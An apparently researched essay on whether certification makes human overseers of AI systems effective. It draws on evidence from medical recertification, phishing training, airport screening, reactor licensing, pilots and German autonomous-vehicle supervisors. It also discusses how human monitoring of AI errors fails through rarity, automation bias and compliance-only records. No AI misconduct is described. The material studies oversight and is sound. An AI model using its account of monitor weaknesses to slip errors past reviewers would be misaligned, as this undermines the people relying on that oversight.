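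Renewal exams seem to identify weaker doctors. Among almost 48,000 American internists, those who did not pass the exam within ten years were about twice as likely to face later discipline from a state medical board. The amount of continuing education their state required made no difference to that risk.

### Replacing the ten-year exam with quarterly questions

ABIM now offers an alternative to its ten-year exam. Doctors answer up to 30 questions online every quarter, may look things up, and learn immediately whether each answer was right. They receive a pass-or-fail result after five years. In 2026, 85% of doctors due for assessment chose this option, according to ABIM's *In this edition of News and Notes…* (2026).

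ABIM (2025) reported on more than 4,000 hospital doctors who took the quarterly assessment. Patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter had 4.1 fewer deaths per 1,000 stays within seven days of admission than patients of doctors who scored in the bottom quarter. The deaths occurred in the two years before the doctors started the assessment, so learning from the questions can't explain the difference.

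*Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved*, a post on the blog Sensible Medicine, makes this objection and adds that the doctors had volunteered for the assessment and that three of the researchers worked for ABIM. It also calls the difference "pure noise", but chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, and Gray and colleagues had found a similar one for the initial certification exam. Still, as the post says, a randomised trial could compare the assessment with ordinary continuing education.

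According to the blog, doctors in the second and third quarters did almost as well as those in the top one, with 3.8 and 3.9 fewer deaths per 1,000 than the bottom quarter. The scores therefore distinguished the weakest doctors from the rest but did not clearly rank the others, which supports a minimum standard more than a series of grades. However, ABIM reports that 98% to 99% of certificates due each year meet its assessment requirement, so readers can infer little about a doctor's score from a current certificate.

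Gray, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment as a driver for learning*, surveyed endocrinologists who were taking the assessment. Of the 1,015 who responded, about 95% reported learning from it, and 54% said they had changed their patients' care or planned to. Among those who had seen a progress report, 77% of doctors with low scores said it had prompted them to study, compared with 60% of those with high scores. The survey did not measure whether the doctors actually studied or whether the changes in care helped patients.

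Participants may use AI tools to answer the questions, as they might at work. This suits a test of how well a doctor works with her usual resources. But an AI overseer also needs to show that she can judge a case without the system, or her score may partly reflect the ability of the software she is supposed to check.

### Phishing training at a large hospital system

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, who had to notice such emails while treating patients, paying invoices or doing other work.

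The organisation randomly divided its staff into five groups and sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked on the link went straight to a lesson. This was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and it gave either general advice or advice about that email. Those who clicked in the fifth group saw only an error message.

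The average click rate on the emails was 1.7 percentage points lower among employees in the four training groups than among those in the group without lessons. After adjustment, the trained employees' odds of clicking were 9.5% lower. The choice of email affected click rates far more, as these examples show.

| Subject of the email | Clicked, no lessons | Clicked, range across the four training groups |
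|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| New vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

An employer without a comparison group could easily misread such results. If it sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June, the failure rate would fall from about 31% to 2% even if nobody had learned anything. An employer who tests AI overseers with obvious errors one year and subtle ones the next could likewise misread the change in their scores.

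Staff also had to complete an online course every year, with videos and quizzes that dealt heavily with phishing. Those who had taken it within the past month did no better than those who had taken it more than a year earlier. The researchers did not randomly assign the dates, but the dates were spread out fairly arbitrarily because new employees start throughout the year.

Employees randomly assigned interactive lessons did about as well as those assigned pages to read. Comparing employees by whether they finished a lesson is less fair, but it favored the interactive lessons. Among employees who received them, those who had completed one had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who had completed none. The employees who completed a lesson may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues argue against this explanation because employees who finished a page of reading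 showed no such advantage. However, finishing an interactive lesson required answering every question, so it may have selected more strongly for careful people.

The study measured only clicks, so it can't show whether the lessons improved anyone's judgement. An employee who ignored every email about vacations, including the real ones, would have done well. Some of the small improvement could therefore have come from employees becoming more suspicious and ignoring more real emails.

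Results may be better for AI overseers, because checking is part of their job, whereas most hospital staff open an email to get something else done. Phishing emails are also designed to deceive, unlike most AI errors. But an overseer with a long queue faces a similar problem, because most items are fine and the few bad ones look much like the rest.

### Why training fades or fails to reach the job

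Many employees in San Diego spent little time on the lessons. More than half of the visits to a lesson page lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the lessons. Those who did not click on an email received no lesson, although avoiding one email poorly predicted whether they would avoid later ones. By the end, 56% of staff had clicked at least once, and hundreds had avoided the first seven emails but fell for the eighth.

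Making people take the training does not seem to solve this. Ho and colleagues describe a study of employees at another American healthcare organisation who had failed at least five phishing simulations. After a mandatory intensive course, they still failed more often than their colleagues.

Training can even make performance worse. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a 15-month test at a large company of voluntary lessons that a security firm had designed according to accepted guidelines. Among employees offered a lesson after clicking, 801 clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 in the group without lessons.

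*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost et al., 2024) reports a later experiment on what makes phishing training effective when it does help. It concludes that the benefit comes from the periodic reminder that phishing exists, since employees rarely read the training content. It describes phishing as a problem of attention more than knowledge, even for the employees who fall for it most often.

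*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jensen and colleagues that fits this explanation. Among 355 students and staff at a university, some received more rules for spotting phishing, some received mindfulness training, which aims to improve attention, and some received no training. Ten days later, the mindfulness group was less likely than either of the other groups to fall for a simulated attack.

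What people do learn fades quickly without practice. Ho and colleagues review earlier studies in which employees and students scored higher on security quizzes just after training, but the gain disappeared within four to five months, or in one study after a month. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Medical knowledge decline* that physician assistants lose knowledge after certification mainly in areas they seldom use. An overseer whose system rarely fails would be at particular risk of forgetting, because she seldom uses what she knows about its failures.

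Practitioners can also fail to apply new knowledge for several reasons. In *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, Rottman, Caddick and colleagues (2023) explain that a doctor must first hear about a new standard of care, then learn it, agree with it, feel able to apply it and remember it at the right moment. If the housing officer had an 80% chance of completing each of these five steps, she would apply a new rule only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A better course might help her learn the rule without helping her remember it when she has a relevant file in front of her.

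She is also unlikely to notice the problem herself. Rottman and colleagues report that people underestimate how much they will forget, which makes it risky to let overseers decide when they need a refresher.

### Does practice with feedback do better?

Defenders of continuing education can reply that most of these programmes teach badly. Rottman and colleagues, whose work ABIM helped commission, cite strong evidence that people remember information better when they have to recall it, especially if they get feedback and the tests are spread over time. Much of this research covers a school term or academic year, so it is less clear how well the benefits last over a career.

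Telling people how they are performing at work has only a modest effect on its own. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* covers 292 trials in which health professionals saw how their practice compared with a standard or target. The median improvement in desired practice was 2.7 percentage points and the mean was 6.2, similar to the figures for courses. More than half of the feedback programmes also included education, so these gains may not come from feedback alone.

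OHRI, a Canadian medical research institute whose members contributed to the review, advises employers on making feedback more effective. It recommends giving people figures about their own work instead of their team's, choosing measures with plenty of room for improvement, and comparing people with the best performers.

However, a periodic report on a doctor's prescribing differs from practice at spotting errors. If the housing officer hears in June that she missed 12 wrong drafts in the spring, she may no longer remember why she approved them, whereas if she learns of a miss within minutes, she can reopen the file and see which figure she should have questioned. Immediate feedback helped the trainees in Bahner and colleagues' spacecraft experiment, but only with the type of error they had practised on, so the choice of practice cases matters as much as the feedback.

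### When should an AI overseer renew?

A fixed expiry date suits work that changes slowly. Suppose the housing office renews its officers' certificates every January, and the supplier updates the AI system in April, July and October. For nine months of the year, the officers hold valid certificates for a version no longer in use. Interface's proposal to reassess overseers every year and whenever the system changes would close this gap, but a full reassessment after every minor update would take a lot of time, and staff might come to treat it as a formality.

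The office could instead base the amount of retraining on how much the software's errors change. Before an update, it could run the old and new versions on the same few hundred past applications whose correct outcomes it knows. If the errors were of the same kinds and about as frequent, a short notice to officers would be enough. If the new version had stopped misreading self-employment income but started to overlook dependent children, officers would need practice on files with the new error before they approved any more drafts. The office should also compare errors before and after a change in housing law or in the kinds of people applying, even if the software stays the same.

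Some triggers for a new check should depend on the officer. She might need one after several months away, after moving to a different type of case, or when appeals show that she has approved a series of similar mistakes. She should also regularly decide some cases without a draft, because her judgement could weaken even if the system doesn't change.

ABIM's quarterly questions are a reasonable format for routine checks, since they present a few cases at a time and explain each answer immediately. But ABIM can combine five years of answers before deciding whether a doctor passes. An AI overseer's results from two years ago may concern errors that her system no longer makes, so the office would have to judge her on fewer cases, all of them recent, or give her more cases over a shorter period.

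Reminders can be scheduled separately from training and more often. If Lain and Jost are right that reminders account for most of training's benefit, a brief weekly example of a draft that someone wrongly approved might help officers more than an extra hour of annual training. Nobody appears to have tested this with AI overseers, and officers might soon ignore the reminders too. To tie retraining to updates, the office must know when the system changes, so its contract should require the supplier to give notice before each update.

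## What does certification achieve in jobs that consist of watching for rare faults?

Airport screeners, reactor operators and pilots, like the housing officer, must stay ready for faults they seldom see. Their certification comes with repeated tests, practice on rare events and removal from duty after a failure, which makes these jobs the strongest case for a credential. There is good evidence that practice on realistic cases improves detection, but almost none on what the certificate itself adds, because the law seldom lets anyone do these jobs without one.

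### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for target objects in artificial images of baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

One reason is that people become more reluctant to report a target. Signal detection theory gives a rule for a searcher who wants to keep the total cost of her mistakes as low as possible. She should report a target when

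L > ((1 − p) / p) × (f / m)

Here L is how many times more likely she would be to see such an image if it contained a target than if it didn't, p is the share of images with a target, f is the harm done by a false alarm and m is the harm done by a miss. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 1 when half of the images contain a target, and 99 when one in 100 does. Someone who only wants to be right as often as possible should therefore let many rare targets through. But if a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold drops back to 1. Searchers seem to adjust to how rare targets are, but not enough to how harmful a miss is.

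People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. They answer "no" faster and look at fewer objects in each image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Other misses occur when searchers get into the habit of pressing "no" and press it before they have taken in what they saw, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Letting searchers correct their last answer helps with these errors.

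One kind of target can be rare even when targets as a whole are common. Mitroff and Biggs analysed data from a smartphone game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the housing officer's system often misreads income but very rarely confuses two applicants, she could become good at catching the first error and still miss most cases of the second.

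Professionals have the same difficulty. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that only three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America are likely to have it. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workflow over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a summary by HealthManagement.org, reports that readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the session. The radiologists knew that every case in the session was part of a study and may have read more carefully, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Still, an exam in which half of the cases contain an error could greatly overstate how many errors an overseer will catch at work.

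The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing searchers to answer more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one remedy helped searchers find rare targets more often. It gave them short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they were told whether each answer was right. It also raised false alarms, so at least part of the gain probably came from searchers being more willing to say "yes".

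Rarity can also have the opposite effect, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change: people start to count borderline items as targets once clear ones become rare. An officer whose AI system rarely makes a serious mistake might begin to reject drafts over trivial wording. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) examines the role of feedback in both effects.

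### Airport screeners

Airports have an unusually complete system for giving staff practice on rare threats. Many European airports first test applicants' visual abilities, according to *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*. New screeners then learn to recognise weapons in X-ray images, where familiar objects can look very different.

Under the EU's aviation security rules, Regulation (EU) 2015/1998, people who operate X-ray equipment must pass a standardised image test to gain certification. They must then train for at least six hours every six months and recertify at least every three years. Those who fail normally have no more than three months to pass before they lose the right to do the work.

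*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* gives an example of such a test. In one experiment, 124 certified screeners judged 128 X-ray images of real bags, half of which contained a gun, a knife, a bomb or explosive material. The researchers chose items that were not in the airport's training software, so screeners could not pass by remembering pictures.

The same research casts doubt on d′, the measure that earlier examples used for the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. When researchers told screeners to stop more bags, their d′ fell, although their ability had presumably not changed. A related measure stayed constant:

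dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(detection rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

When s = 1, dₐ equals d′, but a value of about 0.5 fitted the screeners better. The choice of s can reverse a conclusion. After the course that warned her never to trust the machine, the housing officer's d′ fell from 1.80 to 1.68, but her dₐ with s = 0.5 rose from 0.98 to 1.60. The value of s for X-ray images may not suit housing files, so an assessor would have to estimate s from officers' decisions before concluding that the course had helped or harmed.

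Many airports continue to test screeners during real shifts. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes the system they use, called threat image projection, in which software adds a stored picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener stops the bag, a message tells her the threat was fictional. If she lets it through, a message tells her she missed it. The airport records the answers and can use them to decide who needs more training, but it needs many answers from one screener to judge her fairly.

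Inserting pictures of fictional threats makes targets less rare and gives screeners feedback they would almost never get from real threats. But the pictures work only if they look real, because a screener who learns to spot their slightly odd edges would score well without getting better at finding bombs.

In *Adaptive computer-based training increases on the job performance of X-ray screeners*, Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter (2007) tested whether training carries over to the job. The software made the images harder as each screener improved. Screeners then did better both on computer tests and on the fictional threats in their real shifts, and the improvement extended to items they had not trained on. A later paper, *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, draws a stronger conclusion, citing several studies as showing that screeners need both initial and recurrent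 computer-based training to reach and maintain high detection performance.

An experiment with volunteers helps rule out selection as the only explanation. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, McCarley and colleagues (2004) had people search X-ray images for knives over five sessions. Practice made them better at recognising a knife once they looked at it, but not at looking in the right place. Their performance also dropped when the knives were unfamiliar. Like the spacecraft trainees who learned to distrust only the function that had failed, the volunteers partly learned the particular cases they had practised.

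None of this shows that holding the certificate matters. Professional screeners have passed selection tests, trained for many hours and worked for years, so comparing them with students cannot show which of these made them better. A certificate also doesn't show that two screeners are equally good. For *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used*, researchers divided 80 certified officers into four groups at random, then gave them all a separate competency test to make sure the groups were comparable.

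Certified staff can also fail badly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of up to 95% for baggage screeners, from covert tests at American airports. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got banned items past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The tests covered body searches as well as baggage, and the investigators were trying to exploit weaknesses, so this is not a miss rate for ordinary X-ray images. Still, the result was much worse than anyone would have guessed from the officers' training records.

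### Nuclear reactor operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactor operators in two grades. Under its licensing rule, 10 CFR Part 55, an operator may work the reactor's controls, and a senior operator may also direct other licensed operators. In an emergency, staff may depart from the plant's licence conditions to protect the public, but only if at least a senior operator approves first.

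Candidates for both grades take a written exam, with a pass mark of 80%, and an operating test, in which they handle simulated faults as part of a crew and show examiners how they would carry out individual tasks. Senior candidates answer additional questions. A licence lasts six years and covers a named plant, so an operator cannot simply transfer it to a different reactor.

A nuclear plant must retrain its operators in cycles of no more than two years. Each cycle includes a written exam, and operators take an operating test every year. If they fail, the NRC can require further training before they return to licensed work. To keep their licence active, they must also work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts per quarter. Those who fall short must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before they resume the job alone. By contrast, a general AI course may never check whether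 its graduates still oversee AI.

These rules are impressive, but their effect is hard to measure. Every American plant uses licensed operators, so there is no unlicensed group for comparison, and serious accidents are too rare to show whether plants with slightly better exam results are safer. Simulator scores show only how crews handle the faults that trainers thought to include.

In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and drained cooling water from the reactor. The operators misread the instruments, believed the system held too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. They were licensed, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that candidates from the plant had scored above the national average on Nuclear Regulatory Commission exams. It still judged the operators' training inadequate for what happened. American plants later improved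 their simulators, but they also improved procedures, control rooms and staffing, so the better safety record that followed cannot be credited to licensing alone.

### Breast screening readers

Britain's breast screening service tests its readers through a scheme called PERFORMS, in which radiologists and specially trained radiographers read the same two sets of 60 difficult cases each year. They learn which cancers they missed and which healthy women they would have called back, and can compare their results with those of colleagues across the country. The scheme also identifies readers who score far below the rest so that they can get help.

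A score on 60 chosen cases is useful only if it reflects how well a reader does in daily work. Studies that compare PERFORMS scores with real screening results have generally found a positive but imperfect correlation. Soh and colleagues (2013) reached a similar conclusion about an Australian scheme in *Screening Mammography: Test Set Data Can Reasonably Describe Actual Clinical Reporting*.

In *The "Laboratory" Effect*, Gur and colleagues (2008) found that nine radiologists performed better in the clinic than when they reread clinical cases in a laboratory, and differed from one another more in the laboratory. Gur and colleagues took false alarms into account, which may explain why their result seems to contradict the finding that radiologists miss more cancers in the clinic. Readers in a laboratory may call back too many women because they know that no one will undergo a needless biopsy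 as a result. A test could therefore exaggerate the differences between readers, which is a problem for any scheme that uses scores to award grades.

The service doesn't rely on individual competence alone, since two people normally read each mammogram and a further review settles disagreements. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared this kind of double reading with a system that inserts known cancers to keep readers alert, and the inserted cases did not improve sensitivity over double reading. Planting errors may still be a good way to measure or train people, but an office that wants fewer mistakes soon might do better to pay for a second reader.

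### Airline pilots

European airline pilots normally take a proficiency check every six months, usually in a simulator, and an assessor observes them on an ordinary flight once a year. Pilots who fail a proficiency check cannot fly passengers again until they pass. The checks matter more as autopilots do more of the flying, because pilots get less practice at the work they must take over when the automation fails.

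In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) investigated which skills suffer. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument.

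The pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. The study had 16 pilots and no record of how well they had flown years earlier, so it cannot prove that automation caused the weakness. But it suggests that an assessor should check whether the housing officer can work out an applicant's entitlement without the AI's answer, because she may struggle to do so even if she remembers how to open a file and override a draft.

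Another experiment raises doubts about the checks. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) presented 18 airline pilots with three emergencies from their regular training. The pilots responded well and much alike when the emergencies came in the familiar way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when the same emergencies came as a surprise. They had practised responding to problems more than recognising them.

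An AI overseer's job is mostly to notice errors. An exam in which candidates are told to find the errors in ten drafts removes the hardest part of that job, as a pilot's test does when the engine failure is scheduled. Airports come closer to testing this skill, because screeners don't know which bag will contain a fictional threat.

### Germany's technical supervisor for autonomous vehicles

Germany already has a legal qualification for people who oversee autonomous vehicles. Every such vehicle in regular operation needs a "technical supervisor" who can switch off the driving function and approve manoeuvres remotely. The rules are in a transport ministry regulation, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), which lawmakers last amended in May 2026.

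A supervisor must have a degree or a state technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. She must also complete the manufacturer's training on the vehicle, hold a driving licence for its class, pass a reliability check and have no more than three penalty points on her driving record.

The supervisor may use assistants, who need three years' experience in transport or the motor trade instead of an engineering qualification. The manufacturer must train them at least once a year, including on important changes to the vehicle or its driving function, and each course must end in a practical test with simulated faults. The regulation sets no such yearly test for the supervisor. The assistants therefore face a more relevant check than the supervisor, whose main credential may be a 20-year-old degree.

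The supervisor has real authority. When a vehicle has brought itself to a safe stop, she must investigate the cause before letting it continue. The vehicle's owner must provide suitable rooms and computer systems. If the owner no longer has properly qualified staff, the authorities must withdraw approval for the area where the vehicles run, which is a far more serious consequence than a gap in an employer's training records.

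However, the credential covers only part of the oversight described in Article 14 of the AI Act. Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, the supervisor mainly acts when the vehicle signals that it needs a decision or should be switched off. She does not have to watch every journey for mistakes that the vehicle does not detect. Her training and the assistants' simulated faults could make both groups good at responding to alarms without improving their ability to spot errors that trigger no alarm.

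*Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), from the digital industry association Bitkom, argues that a general degree does not prove that someone can work safely with a specific driving system. It adds that irrelevant requirements exclude capable staff without measurably improving safety. Bitkom represents companies that would save money under looser rules, and it offers no performance data. But the point about degrees is sound, and it supports replacing the degree with a practical test more than simply dropping the requirement.

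Bitkom also wants the law to let a company, not only a named person, act as technical supervisor. That would make it easier to divide the work among a team, but it could make it less clear who has the duty to stop a vehicle, unless the company assigned that duty explicitly.

German government researchers have not settled what competence in this job consists of. *Research Needs in Teleoperation* (2025), a report from Germany's federal road research institute (BASt), covers both remote driving and remote assistance, which the technical supervisor provides. It lists as open questions what training and tests operators need, how often they should be rechecked, what minimum scores would predict good performance, and whether anyone should monitor them while they work. The report warns against adopting the standards used for train drivers and airline pilots, because road traffic is more varied, other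 people are closer, and there is less time to decide.

There is also little experience to learn from. Kellerhoff (2026) reports in *9 Jahre Testmodus* that Germany has tested self-driving buses in public transport for nine years and is still trying to move to regular operation. Two former showcase projects have closed. The trial rules require the supervisor to be on site, so the trials reveal little about how well someone would oversee several vehicles from a control room.

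### What does the title itself add?

All of these schemes combine a title with other measures, and most of the evidence is about those measures. An employer could provide practice and feedback without issuing a certificate.

A job title is also a poor guide to how closely its holder watches. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 British rail signallers, each with at least five years' experience of a system that sets train routes automatically. They recorded each signaller's activity every five seconds for 90 minutes. On average, signallers spent 48% of the time purely monitoring, but the figure ranged from 16% to 73%. It varied widely even between people at the same workstation at the same time of day, with almost identical traffic.

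Balfe and colleagues did not count missed errors, so the signaller who monitored for 16% of the time may have been safe. Many signallers intervened after a period of only watching, so they had evidently still been attentive. Those who intervened least said they understood the system better, which could mean they knew when to leave it alone or that they were overconfident. Either way, the employer could not have inferred from job title and years of service how closely a signaller was watching the trains.

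Removing staff who fail certification can help, but the direct gain may be small. Suppose 100 officers miss 20% of errors on average, and the worst five miss 50%. Removing those five lowers the average to 18.4%. The gain is larger if the worst officers handle the most dangerous cases, or if the prospect of removal makes everyone else practise. There is no gain if the wrong five fail the test.

The title probably contributes most by keeping failing overseers off the job. An employer with a long queue has a strong reason to leave them at their desks, but a licence requirement removes that option. Reactor operators who lose their active status cannot fill in on a busy day, and a German bus operator without a qualified supervisor has to stop its vehicles.

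Such a rule works only if there are enough qualified people. The security firm G4S was contracted to recruit, train and accredit 10,400 staff for the 2012 London Olympics. When it could not supply the numbers it had promised, the government had to send in 10,700 troops and police officers, according to *XRIndex*, which proposes a quick test for identifying promising X-ray screeners. Most housing offices would have no such backup, so they would need spare certified officers or permission to let the queue grow.

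### Where the likeness to AI oversight breaks down

AI errors are often more common than bombs or cancers. In the earlier housing example, 5% of the drafts were wrong, so rarity should reduce detection less than it does in breast screening. As the AI system improves, officers will miss a larger share of its errors, but applicants should still be better off. At the miss rates that Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured, an officer who reviews 1,000 drafts would miss 16 errors if 10% of the drafts were wrong (16% of 100), but only 3 if 1% were (30% of 10). Employers should report both the detection rate and the number of harmful decisions, because the two can fall together.

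An AI draft gives the officer a decision, often with fluent reasons for it, so she must resist a suggestion as well as search for a fault. A traditional X-ray image gives a screener no such suggestion. Radiologists who were good at finding cancers on their own still missed many when an AI system flagged nothing. A test on files without drafts, like a screener's traditional image test, would measure the officer's knowledge of housing law but not her resistance to automation bias.

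Engineers can also describe in advance most of the ways reactors and aircraft fail and build them into a simulator, but an update to a language model can introduce errors that nobody has practised catching.

Finally, when an airport tests screeners by adding a gun to the image of a bag, it knows the gun is there. A housing office can test its officers in the same way by inserting an AI draft with a wrong income figure, then removing it before it reaches an applicant. But if the draft depends on whether someone made herself homeless deliberately, two experienced officers may disagree about whether the AI was wrong. The office could certify officers on income figures and still know very little about how well they handle the decisions that applicants are most likely to dispute.

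## When does a certificate mainly serve as proof of compliance?

A certificate tends to become mere proof of compliance when outsiders can easily check the certificate but not the work behind it. This is often true of AI oversight. An inspector could find out in an afternoon which housing officers had passed a course, but might need weeks to learn how many incorrect AI drafts they had approved. Formal schemes can still bring benefits, but research on certified companies suggests that much depends on how seriously managers put them into practice.

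### Why procedures and practice drift apart

Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often adopt departments, job titles and procedures because society expects them, whether or not they improve the work. An organisation that has them looks responsible, attracts support more easily and can better defend itself against claims of negligence.

But the expected procedure may not suit the work. Enforcing it strictly might slow everything down, and openly dropping it would lose the benefits of having it. Many organisations therefore keep the procedure on paper and let staff work however seems practical. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. They add that these organisations avoid inspecting their own results closely, because an inspection would expose the gap between procedure and practice.

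According to Meyer and Rowan, outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards and government bodies tend to accept credentials at face value because that is easier than inspecting the work. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, as staff may sincerely believe in the procedure and work hard to make things run smoothly despite it.

The theory predicts more decoupling where results are hard to judge. An inspector can easily test whether housing officers catch wrong income figures. When officers decide disputed questions, such as whether someone deliberately made herself homeless, the inspector has more reason to ask about their training instead.

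The sociologist Lauren Edelman extended the argument to the courts. After the United States banned discrimination at work, employers set up grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. Edelman argued that companies first came to treat these as a sign of compliance, and that lawyers and judges later began to infer fair treatment from their mere presence.

*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman and colleagues) tested this on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly deferred to employers' procedures over the period. They were most likely to defer when the plaintiffs had little power and when the legal question concerned something about the employer that nobody could observe directly.

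Both conditions could easily arise in AI oversight. People who apply for housing aid rarely have much power, and nobody can see whether an officer thought about a draft before she approved it. But the evidence comes from American employment law, and European courts may treat oversight differently once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply. Court opinions also show which procedures judges relied on but not how many of them worked, and a judge who gives weight to an effective grievance procedure is not making a mistake.

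### What an inspector of AI oversight can see

Records are attractive to inspectors because checking them takes far less time than measuring how many errors staff miss. Suppose an inspector visits a housing office with 20 officers. Reading their course records takes a few minutes. To learn how many errors the officers miss, someone has to decide a sample of applications again without seeing the AI's drafts. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 applications would take 250 hours. If 5% of the drafts are wrong, that sample would contain about 50 errors, or two or three per officer, which is too few to judge any one officer.

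The employer has a further reason to prefer course records. If it measures how many wrong drafts its officers catch and finds that they miss 60%, it has written proof that it knew about the problem, and it must either spend money to fix it or explain why it did not. An employer that never measures this has only a file of completed courses, so it may look more compliant unless a regulator asks for results.

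Bauer, who called assignment and training "a poor proxy" for the ability to override a system, also argues that an overseer's skill can't be seen in the finished output and decays when the AI system is good. His paper is mainly a formal model of how a company could still prove that its reviewers are capable. The penalties in the model are payments that the company promises to its clients by contract, separate from any fines under the AI Act.

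In the model, a promise can be more informative than a record. Suppose a lender hires a firm to check AI valuations of homes, and the firm promises to pay if it lets an error through. A firm with good reviewers will rarely have to pay, so it can afford the promise, whereas a firm whose reviewers approve everything would lose money on it. The lender can therefore learn something about a firm's reviewers from its willingness to promise. It learns much less from a course record, because a careless reviewer can sit through a course as easily as a careful one.

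The payment must exceed the cost of an error, since the lender won't be able to prove every error the firm missed. If an error costs the lender €100,000 and it can prove 80% of them, the firm must promise €125,000 per proven error to compensate the lender fully on average. If the firm checks valuations with a tool built on the same AI model that produced them, the tool and the model may make the same mistakes, and errors become harder to prove. If the lender could prove only 40% of errors, the firm would have to promise €250,000.

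Courts may refuse to enforce such sums. The UK Supreme Court held in 2015 that a payment for breaking a contract must not be out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party that receives it. Bauer assumes that a court would treat the upkeep of human skill as such an interest only if clients could use these promises to tell capable firms from others. That makes expectations self-fulfilling. If clients expect courts to cut every payment down to the actual loss, they learn nothing from the promises and won't pay extra for skilled reviewers, so firms stop keeping them. A court then finds no skill to protect and cuts the payment.

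With Bauer's figures for England, the tipping point is a payment of 1.77 times the actual loss. If the market expects courts to enforce more than that, expectations rise to four times the loss, the most the model allows. If it expects less, they fall to the loss alone. A long enough withdrawal of insurance could push expectations below the tipping point, because firms could no longer credibly promise to pay. Expectations would not recover by themselves when the insurance returned.

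Bauer checked part of the mathematics by computer, but not the result that determines when a tipping point exists. He chose the figures from legal sources and earlier modelling instead of estimating them from contracts. He also knows of no court that has recognised human oversight skill as a legitimate interest. Companies could avoid the problem by redrafting the payment as part of the main bargain, to which the rule on penalties does not apply. Still, the model explains why good overseers might go unrewarded even when clients want them. It is of little use to people applying for housing aid, because they have no contract with the office in which to demand such a promise.

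### When staff cheat on the test

A training record is even weaker evidence if people can get it without learning anything. Several of the world's largest accounting firms have had this problem, even though they audit other companies.

On 28 June 2022, the accounting firm EY agreed to pay $100 million, the largest penalty the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had ever imposed on an audit firm. EY admitted that many of its auditors had cheated on ethics exams and on courses they needed to keep their licences, including some courses on judging whether clients' accounts followed the rules (SEC, *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating*, 2022).

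According to the SEC's order, more than 200 EY auditors exploited a flaw in the firm's testing software between 2012 and 2015 to pass exams while answering few questions correctly. CPA Practice Advisor's *EY Nailed With Record $100 Million Fine From the SEC* (2022) reports that EY disciplined people and repeatedly warned staff not to cheat, but that between 2017 and 2021 another 49 shared or received answer keys to ethics exams, and hundreds more cheated on courses.

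EY also misled the regulator. On 19 June 2019, an employee reported receiving an answer key. The next day, the firm gave the SEC the impression that it had no current problem with cheating. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Imposes Largest-Ever Audit-Firm Penalty in Exam-Cheating Case* (2022), EY's own investigation then uncovered extensive cheating, but the firm did not correct what it had told the SEC.

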